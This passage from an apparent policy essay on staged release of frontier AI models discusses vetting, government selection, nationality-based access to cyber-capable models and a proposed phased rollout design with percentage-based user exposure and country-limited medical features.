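Vetting can also fail. VKTR reported that an unauthorised group gained access to one of Anthropic's models days after its launch. Still, a developer with 20 customers can ask each of them what happened, which it can't do with every user in a country.

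Government involvement raises a different fairness problem. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report critics' warning that without published criteria or a right of appeal, the government can choose which companies reach the market. Customers face the same problem, since a company left off OpenAI's first list couldn't find out why or challenge the decision. Government testing is easier to defend than government selection, because testers can look for jailbreaks without deciding who may buy the product.

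### Nationality returns

Trusted access is supposed to depend on whether an organisation can use a model responsibly, but it also came to depend on nationality. Four days after the first American organisations got Mythos 5 back, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore access for other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Foreign organisations that Anthropic had already vetted therefore waited longer than some American ones.

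The GPT-5.6 preview also seems to have favoured American companies at first, since OpenAI planned to add some international partners in the second week. OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity has a more lasting geographical limit, because the company is restricting access in what it calls "high-risk jurisdictions". The June order directs federal agencies to help American organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. GovAI's count of mostly simultaneous public launches misses this kind of delay, because a model's public version can arrive everywhere on the same day even if its most powerful abilities do not.

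Countries left out can object that they have no chance to prepare. If only American defenders have the best tool for finding security holes, technicians at a hospital in Nairobi may not find the holes in their own systems before an attacker does. OpenAI raised a similar objection to its own preview, writing that the process kept the best tools from "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them".

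The reply is that defenders in one country can protect people in others. When an American company fixes a security hole in a popular browser, people in Kenya get the same update. The June order also sets up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find such holes and distribute the fixes. Attackers without access have to wait too, and for GPT-5.6 the wait was less than two weeks.

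This is a good reply for short delays and widely used software. It is much weaker for a booking system that one Kenyan firm wrote for a few local hospitals, because no American defender is likely to examine it. An update can also show attackers where the flaw was, which endangers anyone slow to install it. Over a longer delay, as Commey's assumed figures illustrate, well-funded attackers may find a substitute for the model sooner than ordinary defenders do.

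A developer could meet much of the objection by choosing defenders in every country it plans to serve, based on their role. It could admit national cybersecurity agencies, the security teams of large hospitals and the firms that maintain local banking software. Vetting a hundred organisations in fifty countries would take more work than vetting twenty companies, and some governments might use the model for attacks. An American developer may also need its government's consent, as the Mythos case shows.

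### A combined design

A developer can use several of these methods in the same release, each for the harms it handles best. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, include deployment decisions among the areas they examine for unresolved problems, so any combination is a proposal rather than settled practice. For an AI assistant that can write code and give medical advice, it might look like this:

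| Step | Who gets what | Harms it is meant to reduce | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside testers, including several governments', get the full model | Catastrophic misuse | Skilled testers can no longer break the safeguards within hours |
| 2 | Vetted defenders in all target countries get the hacking abilities | Attacks on software | Defenders have had a set time to make repairs |
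| 3 | A random 5 per cent of users everywhere, then 25 per cent, get a version with dangerous abilities blocked | Software faults, faults from training, language faults | The product has had enough use and few enough incidents |
| 4 | Everyone gets the blocked version, but medical dosage advice works only in the first few countries | Harms that depend on local conditions | Local reporting works and incidents stay below the limit |

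The third step doesn't have to take long. With 40 million users in the twenty countries, one week at 5 per cent and three weeks at 25 per cent add up to 32 million user-weeks, enough for a 95 per cent chance of someone reporting the fault in the three-pattern example. A developer using wave entry would find a fault common to all countries about as quickly, but would miss faults in the languages of countries still waiting for the release.

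For harms that take months to appear, the developer can limit a single feature to 5 per cent of users for longer. For example, a feature that lets the assistant act as a companion could stay at 5 per cent for six months or more while everyone gets the rest of the product. That would expose as many people as a launch in one country, and the other 95 per cent would serve as a comparison group.

Dosage advice is different because the developer must learn what went wrong from people outside the product. Suppose a clinic in the first country sees 100 patients a month who use the assistant. If the developer instead gave access to a random 5 per cent of users, the clinic would see five. To collect the same number of cases, the developer would need to train staff in twenty times as many clinics, spread over twenty health systems. In a single country, the developer can pay for good reporting, agree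 on a procedure with one regulator and compare hospital statistics between regions.

Leakage matters little here, because someone who gets around the country restriction to use the dosage function mostly endangers himself. The developer can also hold back that function alone and still sell the rest of the assistant in the waiting countries, where people can use it to write letters or learn chemistry.

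A function should be released country by country if its harm stays close to the user and depends on local conditions, as with dosage advice, instructions for voting and help with welfare claims. Writing working attack code doesn't meet these conditions, so the public in the first country shouldn't get that ability earlier than the public in the last.
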